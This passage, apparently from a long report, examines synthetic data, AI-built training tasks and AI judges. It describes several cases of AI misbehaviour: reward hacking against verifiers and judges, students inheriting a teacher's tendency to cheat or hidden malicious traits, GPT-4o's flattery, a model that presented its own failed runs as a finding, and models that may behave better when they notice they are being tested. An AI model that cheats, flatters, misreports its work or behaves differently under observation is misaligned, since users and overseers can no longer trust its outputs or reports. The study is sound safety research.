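A typical run loses more variance than the average across runs, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few runs whose variance stays high pull the average up. At *n* = 100, the median run keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds. Each run's mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the true value reaches 63% of σ².

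Rare cases disappear first. Values more than three standard deviations from the mean make up about 1 in 370 of the original data, but those same values make up about 1 in 1.4 million on a curve with the same mean and 37% of the variance. Similarly, a model that reads contracts would do well on standard clauses and fail on unusual ones.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), they showed that a chain of models trained only on each other's output inevitably degrades.

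Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't need to throw away their old data. If each model trains on the original data and all the synthetic data generated so far, the error no longer grows without limit.

Estimating the mean of the bell curve shows why. One fit to *n* real samples has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*. If each round replaces the data, the errors add up, and after *T* fits the total is *T* times as large. If each round instead adds *n* samples to the pool, the newest samples make up only 1/*t* of the pool at fit *t*. Their random error then contributes only 1/*t*² as much:

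(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/T²) < (σ²/n) × π²/6

After 100 fits, keeping the data has multiplied the error by 1.63, close to the limit of π²/6 (about 1.64), even though real data then make up only 1% of the pool. Replacing the data has multiplied the error by 100. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* extends the result to other statistical models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, reporting that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But it holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. Both results can be true, since an error can stay bounded and still be larger than it would be with real data alone. Much of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions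 in the literature.

The work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues is more relevant to how developers build models. A specialist usually needs one round of synthetic data, not a hundred, and the better pipelines start with real documents and use outside checks to reject bad answers. The bell-curve example has neither protection. Even so, discarding the real data after a single round doubles the expected error in that example, which is equivalent to losing half the real data.

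To detect collapse, a developer needs a test set of real examples that no model wrote, and separate scores for common and rare cases. A test set generated by the same teacher would have the same gaps as the training data.

### Loss of variety

A dataset can also become monotonous with only one teacher and one round. Niklaus and colleagues noticed this when they compared two teachers that turned web pages into mathematics problems. Models trained on SmolLM2's problems did better than those trained on Qwen 3's, even though Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 and SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time.

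Qwen 3's texts were repetitive. In a larger sample of 10,000, 7,619 began with the same heading, while SmolLM2's texts had 1,897 different openings. The two teachers also differ in other ways. For example, SmolLM2's own training included rewriting. Across all the teachers, the link between rigid formatting and worse students was statistically clear but fairly weak, with a correlation of −0.29.

Greco and colleagues recommend having software randomly choose each example's topic, difficulty, style and other features before the teacher writes it. Asking the teacher to be more creative works poorly. When software chooses the features, the developer can count how many accepted examples fall into each group. This check is necessary even if the teacher covers everything well, because a filter that rejects hard examples more often than easy ones will make the dataset easier.

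Removing near-duplicates also helps keep training data varied. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a model produced ideas in 200 successive batches. Variety fell steadily under every method that allowed near-copies. Software that rejected ideas too similar to earlier ones preserved more variety, and changing the prompts over time as well preserved the most. A developer can easily detect a loss of variety by counting repeated openings and measuring how similar the examples are from batch to batch.

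### Hidden traits of the teacher

Students also pick up a teacher's opinions and habits. A filter can catch these when they are visible in the text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) removed examples with phrases such as "our nation" after finding that some teachers' answers promoted nationalistic views. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a trait can pass to the student even when nothing in the text reveals it.

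Researchers told a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before. A harmful trait could spread in the same way. Another model, which had become broadly malicious after being trained to write insecure code, wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Filters kept only correct and harmless reasoning, but a student model trained on it still gave some malicious answers to unrelated questions.

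Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and had other models search for the trait, but neither method reliably found it. The effect depended largely on the teacher and student having the same base model. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on the same model, but not one built on Qwen2.5.

They also proved a theorem that explains this condition. A simplified version runs as follows. Suppose the student has the original weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights away from them by a small amount Δ. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each weight on each output. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. The part of this step that points in the teacher's direction is proportional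 to:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights. The theorem also covers only one small step and does not guarantee that a full training run will transfer any particular trait.

Later experiments found that the effect can be strong but is easily disrupted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student given a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers about animals when its standing instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions it did so in 13%, close to the 9% before training. The effect peaked at a medium adapter size and vanished when training changed all the model's weights. This is only partly reassuring, because adapters are one of the cheapest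 ways to make a specialist.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals to skills and behaviours. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27% to 44%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27%. Restricting the adapters to certain parts of both models raised the result to 60%. In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at computer chess. A student trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

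The chess student was trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next tokens, as well as on plain text. Without these probabilities, students learned almost nothing on the hardest skill tested. A developer who trains only on finished text therefore probably runs a smaller risk, but the letter-counting result shows that some risk remains.

Two recent methods can look for a trait without anyone knowing beforehand what it is. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for an instruction that would make the original model likely to produce the suspicious data. They first find a string of numbers that works as an instruction, then ask the model to put it into words, and keep the wordings that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the result named the teacher's favourite animal. The method sometimes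 found the trait even when the student had not acquired it, so a developer could screen a dataset before training on it.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, examine the student models instead. They fine-tune copies of one model on several very different datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. The changes a task requires vary between datasets, whereas a hidden trait should cause much the same change every time. Exaggerating the shared change makes the model bring up the trait in unrelated conversations, and subtracting it removes the trait with almost no loss of skill. But the method always finds some shared change, even without a hidden trait, so a person has to judge what it means. Tests of both methods have mostly used animal preferences, which are much easier to recognise than a tendency to cheat only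 when nobody is checking.

The simplest precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model from the student's, but Hu and colleagues cite later work in which traits still passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Keeping the teacher's text out of the training data isn't enough either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers still picked up a judge model's hidden trait through the judge's scores.

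## Using AI to build practice tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt many times and a score for each attempt, but it doesn't need example answers. The score often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the model's work, such as a test suite for code.

People used to build most of these tasks by hand, which limited the skills developers could train. At the rate Reed reported, an engineer spends a week on each environment. Mathematics and programming needed less of this work, because many mathematics problems come with answers and many software projects come with tests. To train a model to process insurance claims, a developer would first have to write an imitation claims system, fill it with customers and invent claims with known correct outcomes.

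### How an agent builds an environment

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an agent that does all of this. The agent starts with a category of task, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. It collects data from the internet, such as hotels and their prices, and stores the data in a database. It then writes tools for using it, including one that lists every hotel in a given city.

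Next, the agent proposes a simple task and writes two programs, a solution and a verifier. If the solution fails the verifier, the agent changes one or the other until the solution passes. The agent then makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs each time and adding tools if the existing ones aren't enough. The solution may call the tools and do calculations but may not read the database directly. Otherwise the agent could create a task that looks solvable but depends on information the trained model can't reach.

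One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding such a plan requires searching a huge number of combinations, but checking a proposed plan takes only a few comparisons.

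DeepSeek then trained a model on the tasks and kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These were still hard: on a random sample of 50, the model that had helped create them succeeded 12% of the time, and the best of three competing models 62%.

The company also tested whether the practice carried over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone substantially improved a model on three tests of tool use whose tools had not appeared in training. Training only on search and programming did not improve it on those tests. This is good evidence that new environments can widen a model's range of skills, at least for work that consists of operating software.

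Entirely synthetic tasks made up only about 5% of the agent tasks in the report. For the 24,667 programming tasks, DeepSeek started from real bug reports and the fixes people had written for them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. People had already supplied the problem, the solution and the tests, and the agent took over the tedious work of setting up old software.

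By September 2026 DeepSeek had divided the work among several agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one agent that chooses a software project and designs a task, and another that sets it up, writes the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more agents attempt the task. An inspector then looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes any problems. This is safer than having one agent do everything, because an agent that misunderstands its own task can make the same mistake in both the solution and the tests.

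DeepSeek also trains its model to build better tasks, rewarding it when they are difficult and free of serious flaws. The company calls this ability "far from perfect", but credits better data and environments with essentially all of the gains from post-training. Although this is partly because it deliberately kept to standard training methods, the result shows how much a developer can gain from better practice tasks alone.

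*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) built more than 6,000 computer-use tasks at an average cost of only $0.60 per recorded attempt. It chains easy subtasks into harder tasks, so the agent building a task handles one small step at a time, while the agent solving it must complete the whole sequence. Leading agents at the time completed 18% of tasks at the first difficulty level and 4% at the sixth, an average relative drop of about a quarter per level.

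Specialist fields need more help from people. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model for semiconductor engineering. Its developers used a pipeline to turn expert-reviewed scenarios from real work into interactive environments and to generate multi-step tasks. They then used the same pipeline for game development, which suggests that much of the software is reusable. Each new field will still need its own scenarios, and probably its own experts.

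### Choosing the right difficulty

A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. In its simplest form, each attempt gets a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each pass has a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the passes and less likely to repeat the failures. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

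If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts give a mixed result is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 8% when the success rate is 1%, and 99% when it is 50%. On the harder task, the developer needs about 104 attempts on average to get one group the model can learn from. On the easier one, eight are almost always enough. Using 64 attempts per group at a 1% success rate raises the chance of a mixed result to 47%, but that is only about six times as high for eight times the computing.

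An average success rate can hide this waste. If the model had a 12% chance of solving each of DeepSeek's 50 sampled tasks, it would have solved about 40% of them at least once in four attempts. It solved only 26%, so its successes were probably concentrated on a few fairly easy tasks, and it had almost no chance of solving many of the others.

The right difficulty also changes during training, because a task the model solves half the time today may be too easy next week. A fixed collection of tasks therefore becomes less useful over time, but a model that proposes new tasks can make them harder as the solving model improves.

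### Models that set their own tasks

In one form of self-play, one model proposes tasks and another copy or version of it tries to solve them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model for both roles. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail. Otherwise, it is the share of attempts that fail.

This rule seems to favour tasks the solver can almost never do. On such a task, however, a small group of attempts will usually all fail, and the proposer then gets nothing. With *n* attempts, its expected reward is:

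(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is highest when the success rate is about 26%.

| Solver's success rate | Chance of a mixed result in eight attempts | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 91% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.10 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.01 |

Tasks with success rates of 10% and 90% are equally likely to give a mixed result, but the proposer's reward is almost five times as large for the harder task. That seems sensible, since the solver has more left to learn from it.

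Each task in *Absolute Zero* involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The proposer doesn't need to know the right answer, because the computer finds it by running the program. Software rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when it runs them twice. The process started from one program that returned its input unchanged.

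The main experiment used a seven-billion-weight model already specialised in code. Its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming tests. Its overall average of 50.4 was slightly above the 48.6 scored by the best comparable model trained on tasks people had selected. But the best model trained on selected mathematics problems did better in mathematics, scoring 45.8, so practice with code did not fully replace practice in mathematics.

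The gains also depended on the model. Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2 points and occasionally produced disturbing reasoning. Training it on selected mathematics problems instead raised its score by 4.5 points. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since all these models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text.

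Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed even the program that checks the answers. One model writes questions, another answers each several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If a share *a* of the answers agree with it, then according to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on this method, the question writer earns:

1 − 2|a − 1/2|

The reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree. Training then uses only questions within a difficulty range that people set. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) points out that this filter requires a set of trial answers for every candidate question.

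After three rounds, Huang and colleagues report modest average gains on tests of general ability: 3.81 points for one model and 3.65 for another. The method rewards questions on which the solver is unsure, but the solver's most common answer to those questions is also more likely to be wrong.

Later researchers found that self-play tends to stop working after early progress. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes this to reward hacking, getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A proposer that earns its reward from the solver's success rate learns to write artificially complicated problems. For example, the solver could make careless slips on a long sum with many pointless steps just often enough to earn the proposer a high reward, but practising such sums would teach the solver very little.

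The obvious remedy is to reward the proposer for what the solver learns. A developer could train a copy of the solver on each group of new problems and measure its improvement on a set of reference problems, but that takes an extra training run every time. *CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a cheaper estimate. Let *g* be the direction in which training on a new task would change the solver's weights, and *h* the direction that would most quickly improve its score on the reference problems. For a small training step of size η, the score changes by approximately:

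η(g · h)

The proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that point in a useful direction. For programming, the reference problems are a fixed outside collection with known solutions. Whoever chooses that collection is again deciding what is worth learning, although choosing it takes far less work than writing every task.

Filtering generated tasks before training may matter more for stability than how the proposer earns its reward, according to a finding cited in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026). But filtering cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. *Tool-R0* (2026), which applied self-play to using software tools, notes that progress often stalls near the limit of what the original model knew, and recommends bringing in outside information.

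A model can get some of that information by exploring. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model at the company Induction Labs explored a computer's command line and reached up to five times more varied situations. The company used this experience to train a world model, which predicts how a setting will respond to an action. This stage needed no human-supervised data, and the world model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test it had not trained on. Command lines are ideal for this because running a command immediately shows whether a prediction was right. Predicting what a computer will do is also easier to check than deciding what it should do, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where someone has to define success.

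### Verifiers that accept wrong work

A verifier can accept wrong answers, and even a small error rate matters a great deal on hard tasks. Suppose it always accepts correct work and also accepts a share *f* of wrong attempts. The share of rewards that goes to wrong work is then:

(1 − p)f / [p + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds half the time, only about 2% of its rewards go to wrong answers. If it succeeds 1% of the time, about 66% do, and training mostly teaches it to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

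Keeping only tasks that a model has solved at least once doesn't prevent this. Suppose a task is impossible and its verifier mistakenly accepts 2% of attempts. If a model makes 100 independent attempts, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes and the filter keeps the task. The filter can remove impossible tasks if their verifiers are strict, but it tends to keep the rest.

A better check is to have two programs solve the problem independently. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (Mehrotra, 2026) tested this with an agent that answers questions about tables of financial transactions. When the agent lacks an operation it needs, it writes one. The system accepts the new operation only if a second, independently written version gives the same results and those results obey a conservation law, much as subtotals must add up to a total.

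This rule rejected all 138 faulty operations in the test. More common rules, such as accepting anything that runs or checking that a model's answers are consistent, accepted most of them. Even if the faults were representative of those that arise in practice, 138 cases are too few to rule out a true miss rate of around 2%. Both programs can also be based on the same misreading of the question, and many tasks have no check comparable to a total that must add up.

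DeepSeek rechecks a task's quality whenever a new training run uses it, with the attempts from that run as evidence. This is valuable because a stronger model may find a way to cheat that earlier models missed.

### Tasks that only look different

Thousands of tasks are of little use if they all exercise the same skill. A problem about two taps filling a bath and one about two people painting a house share almost no words, but the same equation solves both. Judging variety by word overlap would wrongly count them as varied.

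*R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a diversity illusion and describes a second form. A proposer may produce varied tasks in each round but return to the same few kinds in later rounds, which a check within each round can't detect. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that task variety stops growing early in training, around the time the solver stops improving, and that standard diversity measures miss this plateau in variety.

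Games such as Go avoid much of this problem because the rules define the legal moves and the objective, and an improving opponent forces a player into new positions. A proposer that writes in ordinary language has no such rules, so it can keep returning to familiar subjects. One remedy is to have the model write each question about a passage from a real document, an approach that *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes in its survey of earlier work. Another is to keep an archive with separate places for different kinds of solution, so that one successful kind can't crowd out the rest. The developer still has to decide which differences matter. For a model that reads contracts, varying the type of clause would be more useful than varying the names of the companies.

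### Simulated tools and real ones

Real business software is slow and awkward for an AI model to practise on, and a mistake could send an email or pay an invoice. Developers therefore build imitations. *SynthTools* (2025) describes a pipeline in which language models invent tools, imitate their responses and write tasks that use them. The pipeline produced 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments and 79,925 tasks with checkable answers.

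The pipeline discards any tool that a model can't imitate reliably. This makes the training more dependable but probably less realistic, because the most irregular tools are the most likely to be discarded. An agent that has practised only on the remaining tools may be unprepared for a system that returns half-finished records or rejects a valid request for no obvious reason.

DeepSeek tries to narrow the gap by starting from real use. Employees and outside partners use its latest model in their normal work and can choose to send back records and complaints. The company builds imitation tools that copy the formats and behaviour in these records, then recreates situations where the model failed. This probably works well for common business software, but it can only reproduce problems that someone has already reported.

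Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page, quotes the two researchers as calling synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. DeepSeek's results suggest that this goes too far for software, since practice with imitation tools helped with unfamiliar tools. The objection is much stronger for physical work and, as Reed argued, for work that depends on how people react.

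### Tasks without a cheap check

Some tasks have a clear result but take too long to practise. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) points out that robots have to act in real time, that training a model can take days and that confirming a scientific result can take months. Checking eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, one after another, takes about 22 hours if each check takes ten seconds, but about 667 years if each takes a month. Running many checks at once would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to pay for thousands of experiments. The paper suggests that agents practise on a learned model of the world instead, which helps only if that model is accurate where the agent needs it.

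Other tasks have no agreed right answer. Comforting a grieving customer, writing a good novel and deciding whether to close a factory all involve judgement, and people may disagree about the result even years later. Without a reliable success rate, a proposer can't identify tasks of the right difficulty. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that the proposer's tasks may swing between trivial and impossible, and that it will tend to produce tidy, familiar tasks rather than ones that involve subtle metaphors or rare paradoxes.

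Developers can extend the method somewhat by breaking a vague goal into specific requirements. *QUEST* (2026) describes agents that search for information and write reports with citations. They trained entirely on synthetic tasks built around trees of written criteria. The largest had the best overall results among recent models with publicly available weights and matched or beat some commercial systems. Judge models can score reports against criteria like these, but a report can meet every requirement and still leave out what the reader needed to know.

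Many jobs combine both kinds of task. In contract review, a program can check whether a model found the right notice period, and an agent could generate thousands of such exercises. Whether the client should accept that notice period depends on the client's plans, the other side's patience and how much risk the client can bear. Training a model to give that advice would require lawyers to judge its answers, or years of waiting to see how the contracts turned out.

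## Using AI to grade answers and test models

When a program can't check a model's answers, developers often have a judge model grade them, because paying experts such as lawyers to grade every answer would bring back the human work that AI-written data and tasks had reduced. The judge model's grades can serve as rewards during training or as scores in a final test.

### From human preferences to AI feedback

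The practice grew out of training on human preferences. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, which most find easier than giving an answer a score. Nobody can do this for the millions of attempts in a training run, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts people's choices. It gives each answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

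P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable, and afterwards it can score new answers without people.

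In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic replaced many of the human choices with a model's. The team wrote a list of principles about avoiding harm. A model answered harmful requests, then criticised and rewrote its answers using one of the principles, and the team fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to new requests. A judge model read each pair with one of the principles and estimated the probability that the first answer was better.

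These estimates supplied about 183,000 comparisons for training the reward model, while people still supplied about 135,000 comparisons of how helpful answers were. AI feedback had therefore replaced human judgments about harm, where a few principles could express what the team wanted, but it had not yet replaced human judgments about helpfulness.

Judge models now often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. For advice on a lease, one criterion might be that the answer warns the client about automatic renewal. "Does the answer include this warning?" is a yes-or-no question, so it is easier to grade consistently than "Is this good advice?" Someone still has to know which criteria matter. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 7,000 evaluations by experts with professional knowledge, each of one answer against one criterion. Developers can test their judges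 against these evaluations.

A report from the research organisation RAND compares five ways to apply a rubric, including giving the judge the whole rubric at once, splitting it into separate criteria, and having software optimise the judge's instructions. It warns that existing judges can disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields and where safety is critical.

An average rubric score can also hide a serious failure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch AI's regular work. The best two met 65% of the criteria that human employees would have to meet, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models. A report like that could score well for structure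 and clarity, so a rubric needs some criteria that fail the whole answer if they aren't met.

Developers also use direct comparison in final tests. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work on these tasks with an expert's. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (71%). But a developer can't tell from these averages whether the grader's mistakes favour a particular model.

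### What a second judge adds

Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers, of which 20% are correct. A judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it passes 1,800 correct and 800 wrong. Only 69% of the answers it passes are correct, even though it grades nine in ten correctly. As with verifiers, when most answers are wrong, even a small error rate can make wrong answers a large share of those that pass.

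A second judge, equally accurate but with errors independent of the first judge's, then grades the 2,600 answers that passed. It keeps 1,620 of the correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones, which raises the correct share to 95%. If it instead makes exactly the same errors as the first judge, it passes all 2,600 answers and the correct share stays the same.

Real judges usually fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that the second judge still passes 90% of the correct answers it receives, and varies how often it passes a wrong answer that the first judge passed.

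| Wrong answers that also pass the second judge | Wrong answers remaining | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 95% |
| 30% | 240 | 87% |
| 50% | 400 | 80% |
| 90% | 720 | 69% |

In the last case, the second judge discards 180 correct answers without raising the share of answers that are correct. The second judge's accuracy on the first judge's mistakes matters much more than its accuracy on ordinary answers.

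Judges from the same model family are likely to share mistakes because they share training data and methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing a judge from another family helps, but the result may still be well short of 95%. A program that checks part of the answer, or a person who knows the subject, is more likely to make different errors.

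### Measured biases

A preference for longer answers was one of the first biases that researchers measured in AI graders. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. The padding added no information, but GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the longer version in 91% of cases. GPT-4 did so in only 9%.

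Judges that resist crude padding can still favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had one model answer the same requests briefly, normally and at length. A judge then compared the brief and long answers with the normal ones. The brief answers won 22.9% of the time and the long ones 64.3%. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more useful. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rates ranged from about 42% to 52%.

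Judges also tend to penalise expressions of doubt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty to answers and compared the verdicts. The phrases affected every judge tested, including GPT-4o, and those expressing uncertainty hurt an answer most. A specialist trained against such a judge could learn to sound sure about a clause it had misread, which would make its mistakes harder for a lawyer to notice.

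The bias most relevant to using AI to train AI is a model's preference for its own output. *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the results of an experiment on job applications. Models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones even when the researchers controlled for quality, with a measured bias of 68% to 88% across major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

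The main difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a model's own answer may be the better one. To address this, Jinming Yang and colleagues built pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Across 20 models, more capable ones were no less biased, and sometimes more so. Scoring several aspects of an answer separately reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average. A model that can't solve a problem may also prefer a wrong answer to the right one regardless of who wrote it, so a study that ignores this will overstate self-preference.

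Newer models still have this problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks in November 2026 and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Human graders scored GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automated benchmarks. If models can't recognise better human work, a developer can't safely rely on them alone to decide when a specialist model has caught up with experts.

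Researchers disagree about the cause. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* links self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) objects that the evidence for this link is correlational. The same stylistic preference may shape both how a model writes and how it grades. If so, removing the author's name would not help much, but rewording the answers might. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025), a set of research slides, reports that some ways of disguising authorship reduce the bias and others don't. It also reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy.

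A specialist can benefit from the bias even if the judge didn't write its answers. Tech Times describes preference leakage, in which a student model learns its teacher's style and then gets high marks from a judge that is the teacher itself, a descendant of it or a model from the same family. A contract specialist trained on one generalist's labels should therefore have a judge unrelated to that generalist. The developer may not know which judges are unrelated, because many companies don't disclose where their training data came from.

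### Training a model against a judge

These biases do more harm in training than in a single test, because training pushes the model toward whatever the judge rewards. Suppose the judge from the example above always passes a wrong answer if it includes an invented court decision. A model that always answered correctly would pass 90% of the time, while one that always invented a decision would pass 100%. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise the score the judge gives by making the model worse. Invented decisions may have been too rare at first to affect the judge's measured error rate.

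This is reward hacking against a judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human grades for every stage of training would have cost too much, they used a large reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised answers against the smaller ones. When they did this by picking the best of many answers, the gain in the true score roughly followed:

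gain = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write, and α and β are positive numbers fitted to the results. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance, *d* = α/β, while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve with the same general shape. Better reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

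The resulting behaviour is sometimes easy to recognise. Bai and colleagues found that models trained too long on AI feedback became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to their answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only an opening phrase, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, which the judge often marked as correct.

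Detecting subtler cases requires comparing the judge's scores with human scores. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and has each copy answer the same questions, which weren't used in training. The judge grades the answers, and people grade a sample of them without knowing which copy wrote each one. If the judge's score rises from 70% to 90% while the human score stays at 60%, the later training has probably taught the model to score higher with the judge without giving better answers. The developer can return to the copy with the best human score and fix the judge before continuing. Checking the answers with a second judge that isn't used in training costs less than human grading, but that judge may make the same mistakes.

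People's approval can mislead training in much the same way. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it withdrew an update that led GPT-4o to flatter its users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests and trials with users looked good, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

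### AI-written tests and automated review

Models can write such tests too. Perez, Ringer and colleagues had models write 154 sets of questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). The questions test for behaviours such as repeating a user's political views back to them. Another model filtered the questions, and people who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. This method could cut the time needed to write a test for a new behaviour from days or weeks of human work to minutes.

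Fixed questions can't show how a model behaves over a long task. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates software tools over many turns, while a judge model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other behaviour. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. A researcher can describe a new concern in a few sentences and then read only the transcripts the judge rated worst. If the judge misses a problem, nobody reads that transcript, though checking a random sample of the transcripts it rated as fine can catch some of these mistakes. A model may also behave better if it notices that the user is simulated, and reading more transcripts doesn't fix that.

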